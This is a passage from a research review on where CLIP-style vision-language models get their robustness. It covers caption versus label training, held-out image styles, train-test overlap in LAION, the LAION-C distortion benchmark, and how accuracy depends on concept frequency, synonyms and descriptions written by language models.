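Xue and colleagues also ran experiments on real captioned images. When they cut the captions down to labels, robustness fell on six shifted versions of ImageNet. For most of these tests they trained only a small network on top of existing encoders, and the proofs assume even simpler networks. The proofs also assume that captions describe the object, which Flickr titles often don't. Fang's experiment tested the text people happened to write, so both results could be true.

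Evidence from larger training runs does not clearly favour richer captions. *SuperCLIP* (2025) reports that raising the share of long, detailed captions in a web-scale training set tends to make CLIP worse. It attributes this to the contrastive loss, and finds that adding a simple classification objective helps the model use the long captions better.

Other work that seems to bear on the question measures different properties:

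- Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, trained on ImageNet-Captions with increasingly descriptive text. The models became more accurate, and their accuracy on a category depended less on how many pictures of it they had seen. This is robustness to unbalanced data and says nothing about sketches.
- *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) finds that captions work better than labels for training CLIP to resist images altered to fool it.
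- *Robust Onion* (2026) finds that more expressive captions made little difference to how well object detectors coped with degraded images, such as pixelated ones. The detectors it tests find objects in a picture by name.

### Holding out a whole style

Fang's result leaves open what kind of variety matters. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on mixtures of images they controlled. They combined ImageNet-Captions with DomainNet, which covers 345 categories in six styles: photographs, clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles. DomainNet has no captions, so they generated them from templates such as "a sketch of a" plus the category name.

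The researchers reserved 15 categories for testing, including banana, lion and saxophone. In the sketch experiment, every model classified sketches of these 15 categories, choosing among all 345 names. The first four rows of the table show four training conditions of similar size, and the fifth shows an upper limit. For the last row, they replaced the sketches with ones from categories outside the 345.

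| Training images | Sketches in training | Accuracy on the tested sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | none | 19.5% |
| Photographs and the four other styles | none | 30.1% |
| Photographs | the 330 other categories | 19.2% |
| Photographs and the four other styles | the 330 other categories | 28.1% |
| Photographs and the four other styles | all 345 categories | 44.3% |
| Photographs and the four other styles | categories outside the 345 | 36.9% |

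Adding other styles raised accuracy on sketches by more than 10 points, although the model had never seen a DomainNet sketch. Clipart and paintings helped most, while infographics and doodles helped little or slightly lowered accuracy. Accuracy was still 14 points below the upper limit. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of the tested categories a few at a time, the gap shrank roughly in proportion to the number added, and it closed completely only with the full set.

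Surprisingly, seeing sketches of 330 categories did not help with the other 15, and if anything did slight harm. The researchers' explanation is that the model learns a shortcut, which is to assume that a sketch always shows one of the 330. It may then match a sketch of a lion to the name of another animal it has already seen sketched. The last row of the table supports this explanation. Sketches of things outside the 345 names teach the model what sketches look like without favouring any wrong answer on the list. The shortcut doesn't come from language, because classifiers trained on labels have the same weakness. They scored 27.4% with no sketches, 22.2% with sketches of the 330, and 30.1% with sketches of outside categories.

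The method failed on doodles. A model trained on doodles of the 330 categories recognised 50.7% of doodles from categories it had seen in that style, but only 1.7% of doodles from categories it hadn't. Removing style words such as "doodle" from the captions didn't help. Kempf and colleagues found that the internal units the network used for doodles overlapped less with those it used for other styles. They suggest that what a network learns about a category in one style can carry over to another only through shared units.

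They also compared CLIP with classifiers trained on labels, and report that CLIP did consistently better, which they put down to richer captions. Their detailed figures are more mixed. With photographs only, CLIP scored higher in all five styles, for example 19.5% against 15.0% on sketches. With sketches of the 330 categories and all the other styles, it led by 28.1% to 22.2%. When they held out a whole style, however, the label-trained classifiers scored higher in four of the five:

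| Style held out | CLIP | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 27.4% | 30.8% |
| Infographics | 13.6% | 14.5% |
| Paintings | 33.8% | 35.7% |
| Doodles | 4.8% | 10.1% |
| Sketches | 30.1% | 27.4% |

The claim that CLIP did better is based on plots of effective robustness, which adjust for accuracy on photographs. According to the appendix, the classifiers sometimes match CLIP when a whole style is missing. The explanation that richer captions helped CLIP is also untested. All the DomainNet pictures had template captions, so any richness could only come from the Flickr text on the photographs, which the researchers did not vary.

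### What the disagreement turns on

Part of the disagreement is about what to hold fixed. Fang's team held the images fixed, which by design excludes the main advantage they credit to captions, the ability to gather varied images. Someone deciding how to build a dataset would count that ability as a benefit of language, but someone asking what a network learns from a caption would not.

The content of the captions matters as well. A decisive experiment would train models on the same large, varied set of images with the original web text, with detailed descriptions and with bare labels, and then compare models that are equally accurate on ordinary photographs. None of these studies did this at CLIP's scale of 400 million images. The direct comparisons of captions with labels used at most about 15 million. Feuer and colleagues warn that trends among models with low accuracy may not continue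 at high accuracy once the loss function changes.

Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) report in *Interpreting CLIP* that when Shi and others measured robustness with YFCC instead of ImageNet as the standard set, no model stood out, including CLIP. This fits Fang's view, because it suggests that CLIP's advantage depends partly on which images count as ordinary.

Crabbé and colleagues also re-examined Fang's ImageNet-Captions models and again found no effective robustness. But these models did represent many distinct concepts, as the robust CLIP models do, and the researchers suspect the captions are the reason. Together with the results on cars and birds, this suggests that captions directly affect which distinctions a network draws, even if they do little to help it recognise a familiar thing in an unfamiliar style.

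## Test images unlike those on the web

If CLIP owes its robustness to varied training images, as Fang's team concluded, the shifted test sets may differ little from what it was trained on. Sketches are new to a classifier trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs, but they are common on the web, where CLIP's training images come from. CLIP may score well on sketches because it can recognise a familiar thing in an unfamiliar kind of picture, or only because it had already seen many sketches.

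### Removing the closest training images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP. They measured how similar two images are in content and style by the cosine similarity of their vectors in an existing CLIP model. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% that had one in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified 35% of sketches correctly when the closest LAION image had a similarity of about 0.38, and up to 69% when LAION contained a duplicate.

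The team then removed the LAION images closest to the test pictures and trained CLIP again. For each test picture, they found the most similar photograph in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test picture than that photograph was. If the closest ImageNet photograph to a sketch of a lion had a similarity of 0.5, they would delete a LAION drawing of a lion at 0.7 but keep one at 0.45. The test pictures were then at least as far from the remaining LAION images as from ImageNet.

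They started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION images and added ImageNet's training photographs. The table gives the percentage of pictures each CLIP model classified correctly.

| Training images | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | none | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Without those closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
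| Without those closest to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Without those closest to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

An ordinary ImageNet classifier with 68% accuracy on ImageNet would get about 14% of the sketches right. The full model's advantage over that baseline was about 36 points, and removing the training images closest to the test images reduced it by five to six. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that near-copies of the test images explain little of CLIP's robustness, which they attributed instead to the scale and diversity of LAION.

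They did not claim to have tested CLIP on an unfamiliar style. If the test picture was a sketch of a dog, sketches of cats stayed in the training set. Removing all sketches would have required deciding what counts as one, and they saw no clear answer for tattoos or for small drawings on objects in photographs.

### Removing all drawings and paintings

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), written a year later by several of the same researchers, draws that line. They use "rendition" for sketches, paintings, clipart and similar images. They count a picture as natural if it keeps fine texture and as a rendition if its texture is flat or simplified. They put collages, pictures consisting mainly of text, and tattoos on a clearly visible hand or back into a third class, "ambiguous".

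One team member labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand. Two others relabelled 3,000 of these, and the majority verdict matched the original label 93% of the time. The team trained classifiers on the labels and set the thresholds for 98% precision on validation images, for both natural images and renditions. These strict thresholds left almost 64% of the 200 million LAION images in the ambiguous class. The team set those aside, leaving 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

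They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different mixtures of 57 million images each. They also cleaned the test sets, because some pictures in ImageNet-R, for example, are ordinary photographs. The table shows average accuracy on five test sets of natural images, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, and on seven sets of renditions, including ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
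|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP's accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when it was trained without them. Swapping in 13 million renditions fully restored the accuracy (second row), so the drop was not due to the natural images being a poor training set for some other reason. Every natural image still had a caption, but the captions did not make up for the missing renditions.

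On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model trained only on natural images was as robust as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Only its robustness to renditions dropped, to levels that Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe as similar to those of ImageNet-trained models. Natural images still helped somewhat, since a model that had seen more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The drop in robustness was about the same at every training size from 4 million to 57 million images. The team expects it to persist in larger models, but that is an extrapolation, since OpenAI's CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

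### Why the two results fit together

Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that their 2024 paper "directly challenges" the 2023 one, but the measurements are compatible because the two experiments removed different images from the training data. When they ran their new classifiers on the 2023 training set, at least 6.4% of it, more than 11 million images, still consisted of renditions. The 2023 model was trained without the drawings most like the test images, but it learned what drawings look like from millions of others, whereas the 2024 model was trained on almost no drawings.

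The later experiment does undermine the 2023 explanation that a large and diverse dataset teaches CLIP features that generalise widely. CLIP copes well with new pictures in a style it has seen often and poorly with a style it has hardly seen. Kempf's much smaller experiments with held-out styles also support this. A larger web collection therefore helps mostly by covering more styles, and the remaining failures are in styles it still lacks.

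### Distortions that are rare on the web

Researchers need new test images to find such failures, because web collections already contain most of the old ones. ImageNet-C, a standard test since 2019, adds noise, blur, weather effects and compression damage to ImageNet photographs. The web has plenty of blurry and badly compressed photographs. In 2025, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, presented a replacement with six artificial distortions:

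- Mosaic replaces each tile of a grid with a small picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts regions of the picture sideways and misaligns the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers pastes on patches of other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.

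LAION-C applies each distortion at five strengths, calibrated so that at the strongest, either people or a mid-sized vision model would be guessing. The original photographs come from ImageNet's validation set and fall into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and tool. Each class has 273 photographs, and the full dataset has 131,040 images.

The researchers give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is. They searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and easily found similar pictures. They also used a standard measure of distance between sets of images to compare each collection's image vectors with LAION's, and got about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Finally, the models did much worse on LAION-C, even when ImageNet-C used the same 16 classes. Photo mosaics and glitch art do exist online, so the evidence supports the claim that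 LAION-C is further from LAION, but not that LAION contains nothing like it.

Low accuracy is the weakest of the three, since a distortion may be hard only because it destroys the information in the picture. Li and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning a large CLIP-pretrained model on more than 336,000 distorted training images. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, so most of the information had survived. The exception was the strongest stickers, which hide about 92% of the object. The fine-tuned model got only 14.3% of those images right, compared with about 6% for guessing. The overall gains on stickers and geometric shapes are uncertain because two tables in the paper give different starting scores for them.

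### Models against people

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on LAION-C, and also ran GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, multimodal language models from 2024, on a sample of 48,000 images. They compared the models with 19 university students, who were tested in a darkened laboratory. Each student saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The students did 600 trials each, 11,400 in all, and could earn a small bonus for high accuracy.

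The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths. EVA is the vision model with the highest overall score, and the CLIP column is for a version of OpenAI's ViT-L fine-tuned on ImageNet labels.

| Distortion | EVA | CLIP, fine-tuned | GPT-4o | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 52.6 | 42.8 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 68.2 | 65.1 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
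| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 49.8 | 45.4 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 55.4 | 54.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 22.4 | 36.5 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 97.2 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Average | 67.5 | 57.8 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

The researchers conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people, whereas a few years earlier people were far ahead. The models' lead comes from the last three distortions in the table. On mosaics the best person still beat every model listed, and on glitched images a second EVA model came within half a point of the best person. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" average combines top scores from different students.

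EVA and the fine-tuned CLIP model had both learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs, the source of LAION-C's pictures. They chose among ImageNet's fixed categories, and the researchers combined their scores into the 16 broad classes. Their results therefore show little about whether language helps a model recognise distorted things. GPT-4o and Gemini, by contrast, received the class names in words. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 50.2%, both between the average person's score and the best person's.

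Models and people also went wrong on different pictures. To measure this, Li and colleagues compared how often two observers agree, in the sense of both being right or both being wrong, with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. If a model and a person are each right 60% of the time, the agreement expected by chance is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If they agree on 70% of the pictures, κ is 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. A κ of 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same pictures. Measured values between models and people were at most about 0.45.

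The researchers suspect that models identify heavily covered objects from the bits of background still visible, as one might guess "fish" from a patch of water, but they didn't test this directly. If they are right, a model can beat people on stickers without seeing the object any better.

### Tests of newer models

Researchers still use LAION-C's distortions, for example in *Back to Source* (2026), which studies models that adapt to changing images as they run. But the two multimodal language models that Li and colleagues tested are several generations behind the strongest of 2026.

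Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested more recent models on everyday distortions. They gave 11 open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families multiple-choice questions about pictures, both unaltered and altered in 133 ways. On MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, the nine models in the main comparison scored between 85% and 91% on unaltered pictures.

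How bad a picture looks to a person did not predict how much the models' scores fell. Severe darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while a mild frosted-glass effect lowered them by 8.1. Turning pictures upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 strongest distortions. The largest drops, up to 34 points, came from resampling or warping the picture. Larger models were not reliably more robust. The worst drop was 33.1 points for the 4-billion-parameter Molmo2 and 33.9 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

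The distortions hurt the models more than those drops suggest, because the models can answer some questions without the picture. The larger Molmo2 scored 88.4% with pictures and 40.0% without, and the worst distortion removed about 70% of that 48.4-point gain. The results show that models much better than the 2021 CLIP still fail on some pictures that people can easily read. Saxena and colleagues did not design their distortions to be rare on the web, though, so the results don't show how these models handle unfamiliar kinds of image.

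### Why these tests leave out unsettled cases

All of these experiments change how a thing looks and keep its label. Li and colleagues describe this formally, with X as the image and Y as its label. LAION-C changes P(X), the mix of images a model meets, and holds P(Y|X), the rule connecting images to labels, fixed. The label comes from the original photograph, so a fish remains "fish" after stickers have covered nine-tenths of it, and anyone who doubts the label can look at the undistorted picture. A wrong answer is therefore a mistake about a settled category, like the mistakes of the people who could not name the pet breeds.

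With Waismann's giant cat, the rule itself is unsettled, and no clearer picture would help.

The researchers excluded such cases. Li and colleagues manually removed photographs that showed objects from two classes, such as a dog with a ball, or that required particular cultural knowledge. Mayilvahanan and colleagues set aside images of ambiguous style. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026), a test of these models on optical illusions, left out ambiguous figures and impossible objects because they have no single correct answer. These choices are sensible, since nobody can compute accuracy without a correct answer.

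The researchers decided in advance how to assign images that could be ambiguous to LAION-C's 16 classes. Their instructions to GPT-4o and Gemini list whales under "fish", couches under "chair", and a person playing with a ball under "ball". Whales are not fish, but a benchmark needs some rule. The instructions also told the models to pick exactly one class even when unsure, and a message on the students' screens urged them to choose before time ran out. Hesitation is one sign of a borderline case, but models and students who were unsure could only guess.

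One of GPT-4o's recorded mistakes shows how much scoring depends on the fixed label. The test image was a photograph of fruit remade as a mosaic of many small pictures. GPT-4o answered "butterfly", explaining that many of the small pictures showed butterflies. The researchers had good reason to mark this wrong, because the question asked for the main object. But someone asked simply what the picture shows could fairly have given either answer.

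A model could therefore score 100% on LAION-C and still do anything at all with the giant cat.

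## Categories rare in the training data

LAION-C's classes, such as dog and boat, are common in any large web collection. Wormsnakes and eggnog also have settled names, but web captions rarely mention them. Researchers have tested how much a model's accuracy on a category depends on concept frequency, the number of image-text pairs in the pretraining data that contain the concept.

### Counting concepts in web data

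In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues compiled 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets: 17 for classification, eight for image generation, and two for retrieval (finding the picture that goes with a caption, or the reverse). The concepts include class names, such as "goldfish" and "brushing teeth", and nouns from the captions and prompts. The team counted how often each concept appears in five pretraining collections of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs: CC-3M, CC-12M, YFCC-15M, LAION-400M and LAION-Aesthetics. They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

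To search the captions, they reduced words to their dictionary forms and indexed the captions by word. A caption matched a name of several words if it contained all of them, so "a snake we saw at night" would count for "night snake". To search the pictures, they gave RAM++, a tagging model, a description of each concept written by GPT-4, and accepted a tag only if RAM++ gave it a probability of at least 0.7. They counted an image-caption pair toward a concept's frequency only if the concept turned up in both the caption and the picture.

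They required both because captions often fail to describe the picture. In 5.3% of LAION-400M's pairs and 36.5% of YFCC-15M's, the caption and the picture shared none of the concepts. When they checked 200 pairs from each collection by hand, they judged 7% and 40.5% to be mismatched.

### Accuracy and the logarithm of frequency

The researchers grouped concepts of similar frequency and averaged the CLIP models' accuracy within each group. Plotted against the logarithm of frequency, the averages fell close to a straight line:

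accuracy ≈ a + b·log₁₀(f)

f is the concept's frequency, and b is the number of points gained each time f grows tenfold. If b is 6 and a model recognises 60% of pictures of a concept that appears in 1,000 training pairs, the line predicts 66% at 10,000 pairs and 72% at 100,000. The first six points take 9,000 extra pairs, and the next six take 90,000. Doubling the number of pairs adds only about 1.8 points, whatever the starting frequency. This is why the paper claims that models need exponentially more data for each equal improvement. The line has to flatten eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

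The table gives the average classification accuracy of four CLIP models by concept frequency. ResNet-50 and the ViT models use different image encoder designs, and ViT-L/14 is the largest of the four.

| Pretraining data and model | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ResNet-50 | 5.1 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 44.3 |
| CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
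| LAION-400M, ViT-B/32 | 47.4 | 46.4 | 50.5 | 56.0 | 65.0 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

From the second column to the last, the ResNet-50 gains about 10 points per tenfold increase and the ViT-L/14 about 6. The ViT-L/14's gains from one column to the next are 3.6, 5.2 and 9.0 points, so a straight line fits them only roughly.

Frequent concepts might score well only because the training data contains near-copies of their test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues used Mayilvahanan and colleagues' method to remove the 50 million pairs most similar to test images from a 200-million-pair version of LAION. Accuracy fell substantially but was still higher for more frequent concepts. The same trend appeared in a model trained on 30 million synthetic pairs, whose mix of concepts differs from the web's, and in models trained with modified versions of CLIP's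 loss. Image generators showed the trend less clearly, and some of the human ratings of their pictures did not follow it consistently.

These controls don't show what would happen if someone added pictures of one rare category. The rarest concepts include many bird species and aircraft variants, which are hard to tell apart at any frequency, and that difficulty may explain part of the slope. An experiment that varied only the number of wormsnake pictures in the training data would answer the question.

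A larger crawl would probably not make the rare concepts much less rare in relative terms. Concept frequencies in CC-3M, CC-12M, YFCC-15M and LAION-400M correlate at 0.63 to 0.97, although different teams collected and filtered them differently. If doubling a collection doubles every count, the formula adds the same small amount to rare and common concepts.

### Concepts with a count of zero

The formula has no value for concepts that never occur, because zero has no logarithm, and the main charts leave them out. An appendix reports them separately, and its results are in the first column of figures above. For the model trained on CC-3M, accuracy on these concepts is far lower than on concepts seen one to 10 times. For the LAION-400M models, the two accuracies are almost the same, and the ViT-L/14 scores slightly higher on the zero-count concepts, at 60.4% against 58.9%. Udandarao and colleagues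 write that zero-count concepts do significantly worse than the others, but for LAION-400M this is true only in comparison with frequent concepts.

The 400 million training pairs probably include some uncounted pictures of "zero-count" birds, because the team set the tagger's threshold high to avoid false matches and accepted that it would miss some real ones. The ViT-L/14's 60% therefore shouldn't be read as its accuracy on things it has never seen. The names may also help, since "red-necked grebe" already describes part of the bird. The table can't separate these explanations.

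### Let It Wag!

Udandarao and colleagues also built *Let It Wag!*, a test set of 290 of the least frequent concepts in LAION-400M. It has about 130,000 pictures, spread evenly over the categories and checked by hand. Half the concepts have a count below 98. However, the selection depends on accurate counts. The list includes ladles and eels, which are not obscure, and partridges, which have a count of 9,489. The researchers say they removed concepts with a count of zero, yet their statistics list three such concepts, including the red-necked grebe.

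All 40 CLIP-style models they tested did worse on *Let It Wag!* than on ImageNet. The paper's main text puts the drop at up to 20 points, but in its full results the drop exceeds 20 points for 26 of the 40. The drop is large even though *Let It Wag!* has only 290 names to choose from and ImageNet has 1,000. These are the scores of four models that share the ViT-L/14 design:

| Pretraining data | ImageNet | *Let It Wag!* |
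|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collection | 75.5 | 45.3 |
| LAION-400M | 72.7 | 46.6 |
| LAION-2B | 75.3 | 51.0 |
| DataComp | 79.2 | 63.0 |

LAION-2B has roughly five times as many pairs as LAION-400M, and its model scores 4.4 points higher on the rare categories, close to the 4.2 that a slope of 6 points per tenfold increase would predict. DataComp has about a billion pairs, half as many as LAION-2B, but its model scores 12 points higher than LAION-2B's on the rare categories. How pairs are selected therefore seems to matter at least as much as their number. Nobody in this study counted the concepts in DataComp, so its advantage could come from having more examples of rare categories, such as wormsnakes, or from having better captions. The best of the 40 models, a larger one trained on another filtered version of DataComp, scored 71.9% on *Let It Wag!* and 83.4% on ImageNet. All 40 date from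 2024 or earlier.

### Counting by synonyms

A concept can look rare because captions call it something else. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) therefore asked ChatGPT for other names for each category and searched LAION's captions for all of them. They then used Llama 2, an open language model, to discard irrelevant captions, because a search for "tiger" also finds tiger sharks and the golfer Tiger Woods. They adjusted the definition they gave Llama 2 for each category until more than 85% of a small, hand-checked sample of the captions it kept were relevant. Using only captions cut the storage for LAION-400M from about 10 terabytes to 60 gigabytes, but the method misses anything that a picture shows and its caption doesn't mention.

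Accuracy again rose with frequency. CLIP models average 60% to 80% on ImageNet but fall below 10% on more than ten of its categories, including the night snake, one of the rarest ImageNet categories in LAION. Parashar and colleagues found that GPT-4V and LLaVA 1.5 also had trouble with a sample of rare concepts, and LLaVA 1.5 failed on all of them.

The researchers also used the synonyms to try to raise accuracy. In LAION's captions, "ATM" appears about ten times as often as "cash machine", the name in ImageNet's list. The researchers replaced each category name with its most common synonym and left the model unchanged. They also tried a more elaborate method, in which they searched LAION for the synonyms, retrieved up to 500 pictures per category, fitted a classifier to CLIP's image vectors for those pictures, and combined it with the names. The table shows the percentage of pictures that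 a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M classified correctly on six of their nine test sets.

| Test set | Original names | Commonest synonyms | With retrieved pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.9 | 63.6 | 65.9 |
| Flowers | 68.0 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Textures | 54.5 | 59.9 | 61.5 |
| Satellite images | 51.5 | 57.5 | 51.5 |
| Aircraft variants | 16.7 | 18.0 | 29.6 |
| Bird species | 63.8 | 64.0 | 74.0 |

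### What the synonyms show about names

Changing a category's name changes its text vector but not the picture's vector, so the 8.6-point gain on flowers comes entirely from the words. CLIP had already learned to tell many of these flowers apart, but the names in the test set did not match what it had learned. So a low score under one name doesn't show that a model can't recognise the category.

The results on birds and aircraft also support this. Synonyms added almost nothing, but the retrieved pictures added 10 points on birds and 13 on aircraft. CLIP had already trained on the collection that supplied those pictures, and its image encoder did not change. A classifier fitted to the pictures alone, without names, still reached 73.1% on birds. The image vectors distinguished the species better than the vectors for their names did.

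*VLMs Need Words* (2026) finds a similar dependence on names when models have to match items across images. The models did substantially better on familiar things with names than on unfamiliar ones, even when their internal representations contained the information needed for the task. The study suggests that a name lets a model solve the problem through language and skip the visual comparison.

A more common name can also suggest the wrong category. ChatGPT suggested "big cat" for "tiger", but a model could easily confuse "big cat" with ImageNet's "tabby cat". Parashar and colleagues kept a synonym only if the text encoder placed it closer to its own category name than to any other on the list. Without this check, accuracy fell to 50.5% on ImageNet and 10.9% on textures, and from 88.8% to 39.9% on pet breeds.

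The check can't show whether speakers would accept two names as equivalent. In a related experiment on image generators, the researchers replaced "newt" with "red eft", and the pictures had the orange-red colour specified in their definition of a newt. But a red eft is the young, land-living stage of one kind of newt, and many newts are brown or green, so the swap gave better pictures of a narrower category. The swap was easy to judge because biologists agree on what a newt is. Where speakers disagree about a category, choosing a "synonym" for it would settle part of the dispute without anyone noticing. A category without a name has no synonym to swap in, though a user might still describe it.

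### Doubts about the frequency account

Researchers disagree about whether any categories were rare in CLIP's training data. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) describes CLIP's 400 million pairs as a balanced set, in which the model had already seen the rare categories of standard tests "in abundance". OpenAI did aim for balance by capping each search term at 20,000 pairs. But Parashar and colleagues point to statistics from MetaCLIP, whose makers collected data in a similar way and published more about it. Its search terms averaged about 1,200 pairs each, and more than half matched fewer than 50. A cap reduces the pairs for common terms but can't add pictures that the web doesn't have. OpenAI has not released CLIP's data, so nobody outside the company can check its balance.

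Frequency is also a poor guide to accuracy where category names overlap. Of the nine test sets that Parashar and colleagues examined, only the texture set broke the pattern. Its categories include "dotted" and "polka dotted", and "smeared" and "stained", pairs that people use interchangeably. More pictures labelled "stained" would not teach a model to distinguish staining from smearing. Udandarao and colleagues found that accuracy dipped on some of the most frequent concepts for models trained on CC-3M and CC-12M. They suspect the cause is words with several meanings, such as "watch" and "fly", and broad words such as "dog" that compete with the names of breeds.

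Counting concepts one at a time also leaves out how they combine. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on photographs whose combination of objects never appeared in the pretraining data. Given a caption, CLIP found the right photograph about as often for these as for combinations it had seen. The geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies predicted its success. If one object occurs a million times in the training data and another 100 times, the mean is 10,000, so the rare object lowers the predicted success considerably. This suggests that CLIP can handle new combinations of common objects but struggles with rare objects.

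*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tested CLIP on synthetic images that show an ImageNet object together with other things. Accuracy rose with how much more often the concepts appeared together in the training data than chance would predict, with a correlation of 0.99 and an accuracy gap of 18%.

The two studies measure different things. Wiedemer and colleagues checked only whether all the objects in a picture had ever occurred together. Three objects may never have appeared together even though each pair is common. Their count also required every object to appear in the caption, and captions often leave out the background, so some "unseen" combinations may have been in the training pictures.

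### Newer models and seldom photographed species

Progress since 2024 has not solved the problem. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 vision-language models from different years on 30,752 pictures covering 560 concept phrases. Newer models did not necessarily recognise more of the concepts, and models with higher overall scores did not improve in all seven of the benchmark's broad categories.

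*FishNet++* (2025) tests models on identifying fish from written descriptions of 35,133 species, and separates frequent species from rare ones. All the open models had serious difficulty. Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal language model, did best on the frequent species, but SigLIP, a CLIP-style model, did best on the rare ones. A ranking based on common categories can therefore mislead someone choosing a model for rare ones. Both models were released by early 2025, and the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

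Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on rare categories, even in a purpose-built classifier. Liu and Burghardt (2026), in *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, worked with 3.7 million pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in North America, where one class makes up more than half the data. Their classifier, which doesn't use captions, got 99.4% of the test pictures right, but its predictions for the rare classes broke down on pictures very different from its training images.

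The wormsnake and the rare fish are old categories with few pictures. A category introduced after a system's training data was collected, such as a new car model, would be a different test. *Let It Wag!* does not provide this test, because its pictures were posted after January 2023 but show things that people named long before. Some researchers invent objects instead, as in *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026).

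*Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) fine-tunes small Qwen models to place a plant or animal at each level of the biological classification, from order down to species. One of its test sets, TerraIncognita, includes insects that field expeditions photographed in Central and South America. Experts believe that many of these insects are new to science, and they can reliably label many of them only at the higher levels.

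The insects are a much easier case than Waismann's giant cat, although his listener also wondered whether the cat was a new species. Taxonomists can usually tell which order such an insect belongs to, and they have an established procedure for describing and naming a new species. Until someone has carried it out, the correct answer from a model is "a beetle, species unknown" rather than the nearest species name.

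## Categories given by description instead of name

A newly discovered beetle has no name for CLIP to match with its picture, but an entomologist can describe it. If CLIP could recognise the beetle from that description, it could use language to identify categories that were missing from its training captions. Researchers first added descriptions to category names, which raised CLIP's accuracy a little. When others removed the names and left only the descriptions, accuracy fell sharply.

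### Descriptions written by a language model

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3, a language model that never saw the pictures, to list features that distinguish each category in a photo. *LLMs as Visual Explainers* (2023) gives a typical list for a hen: two legs; red, brown or white feathers; a small body. Menon and Vondrick attached each feature to the name, as in "a hen, which has two legs", and had CLIP compare the picture with every resulting text. The score of category c for picture x is an average:

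s(c,x) = (1/|D(c)|) · Σ_{d in D(c)} φ(d,x)

D(c) is the set of descriptions for the category, |D(c)| is the number of descriptions, and φ(d,x) is CLIP's similarity between description d and the image. The method picks the category with the highest score. Suppose an image has cosine similarities of 0.29, 0.31 and 0.24 with three descriptions of a hen, and 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25 with three of an albatross. The averages are 0.28 and 0.26, so the method picks "hen", even though one hen description matched worse than any of the albatross descriptions. The method can therefore still classify a hen correctly when part of its body is hidden.

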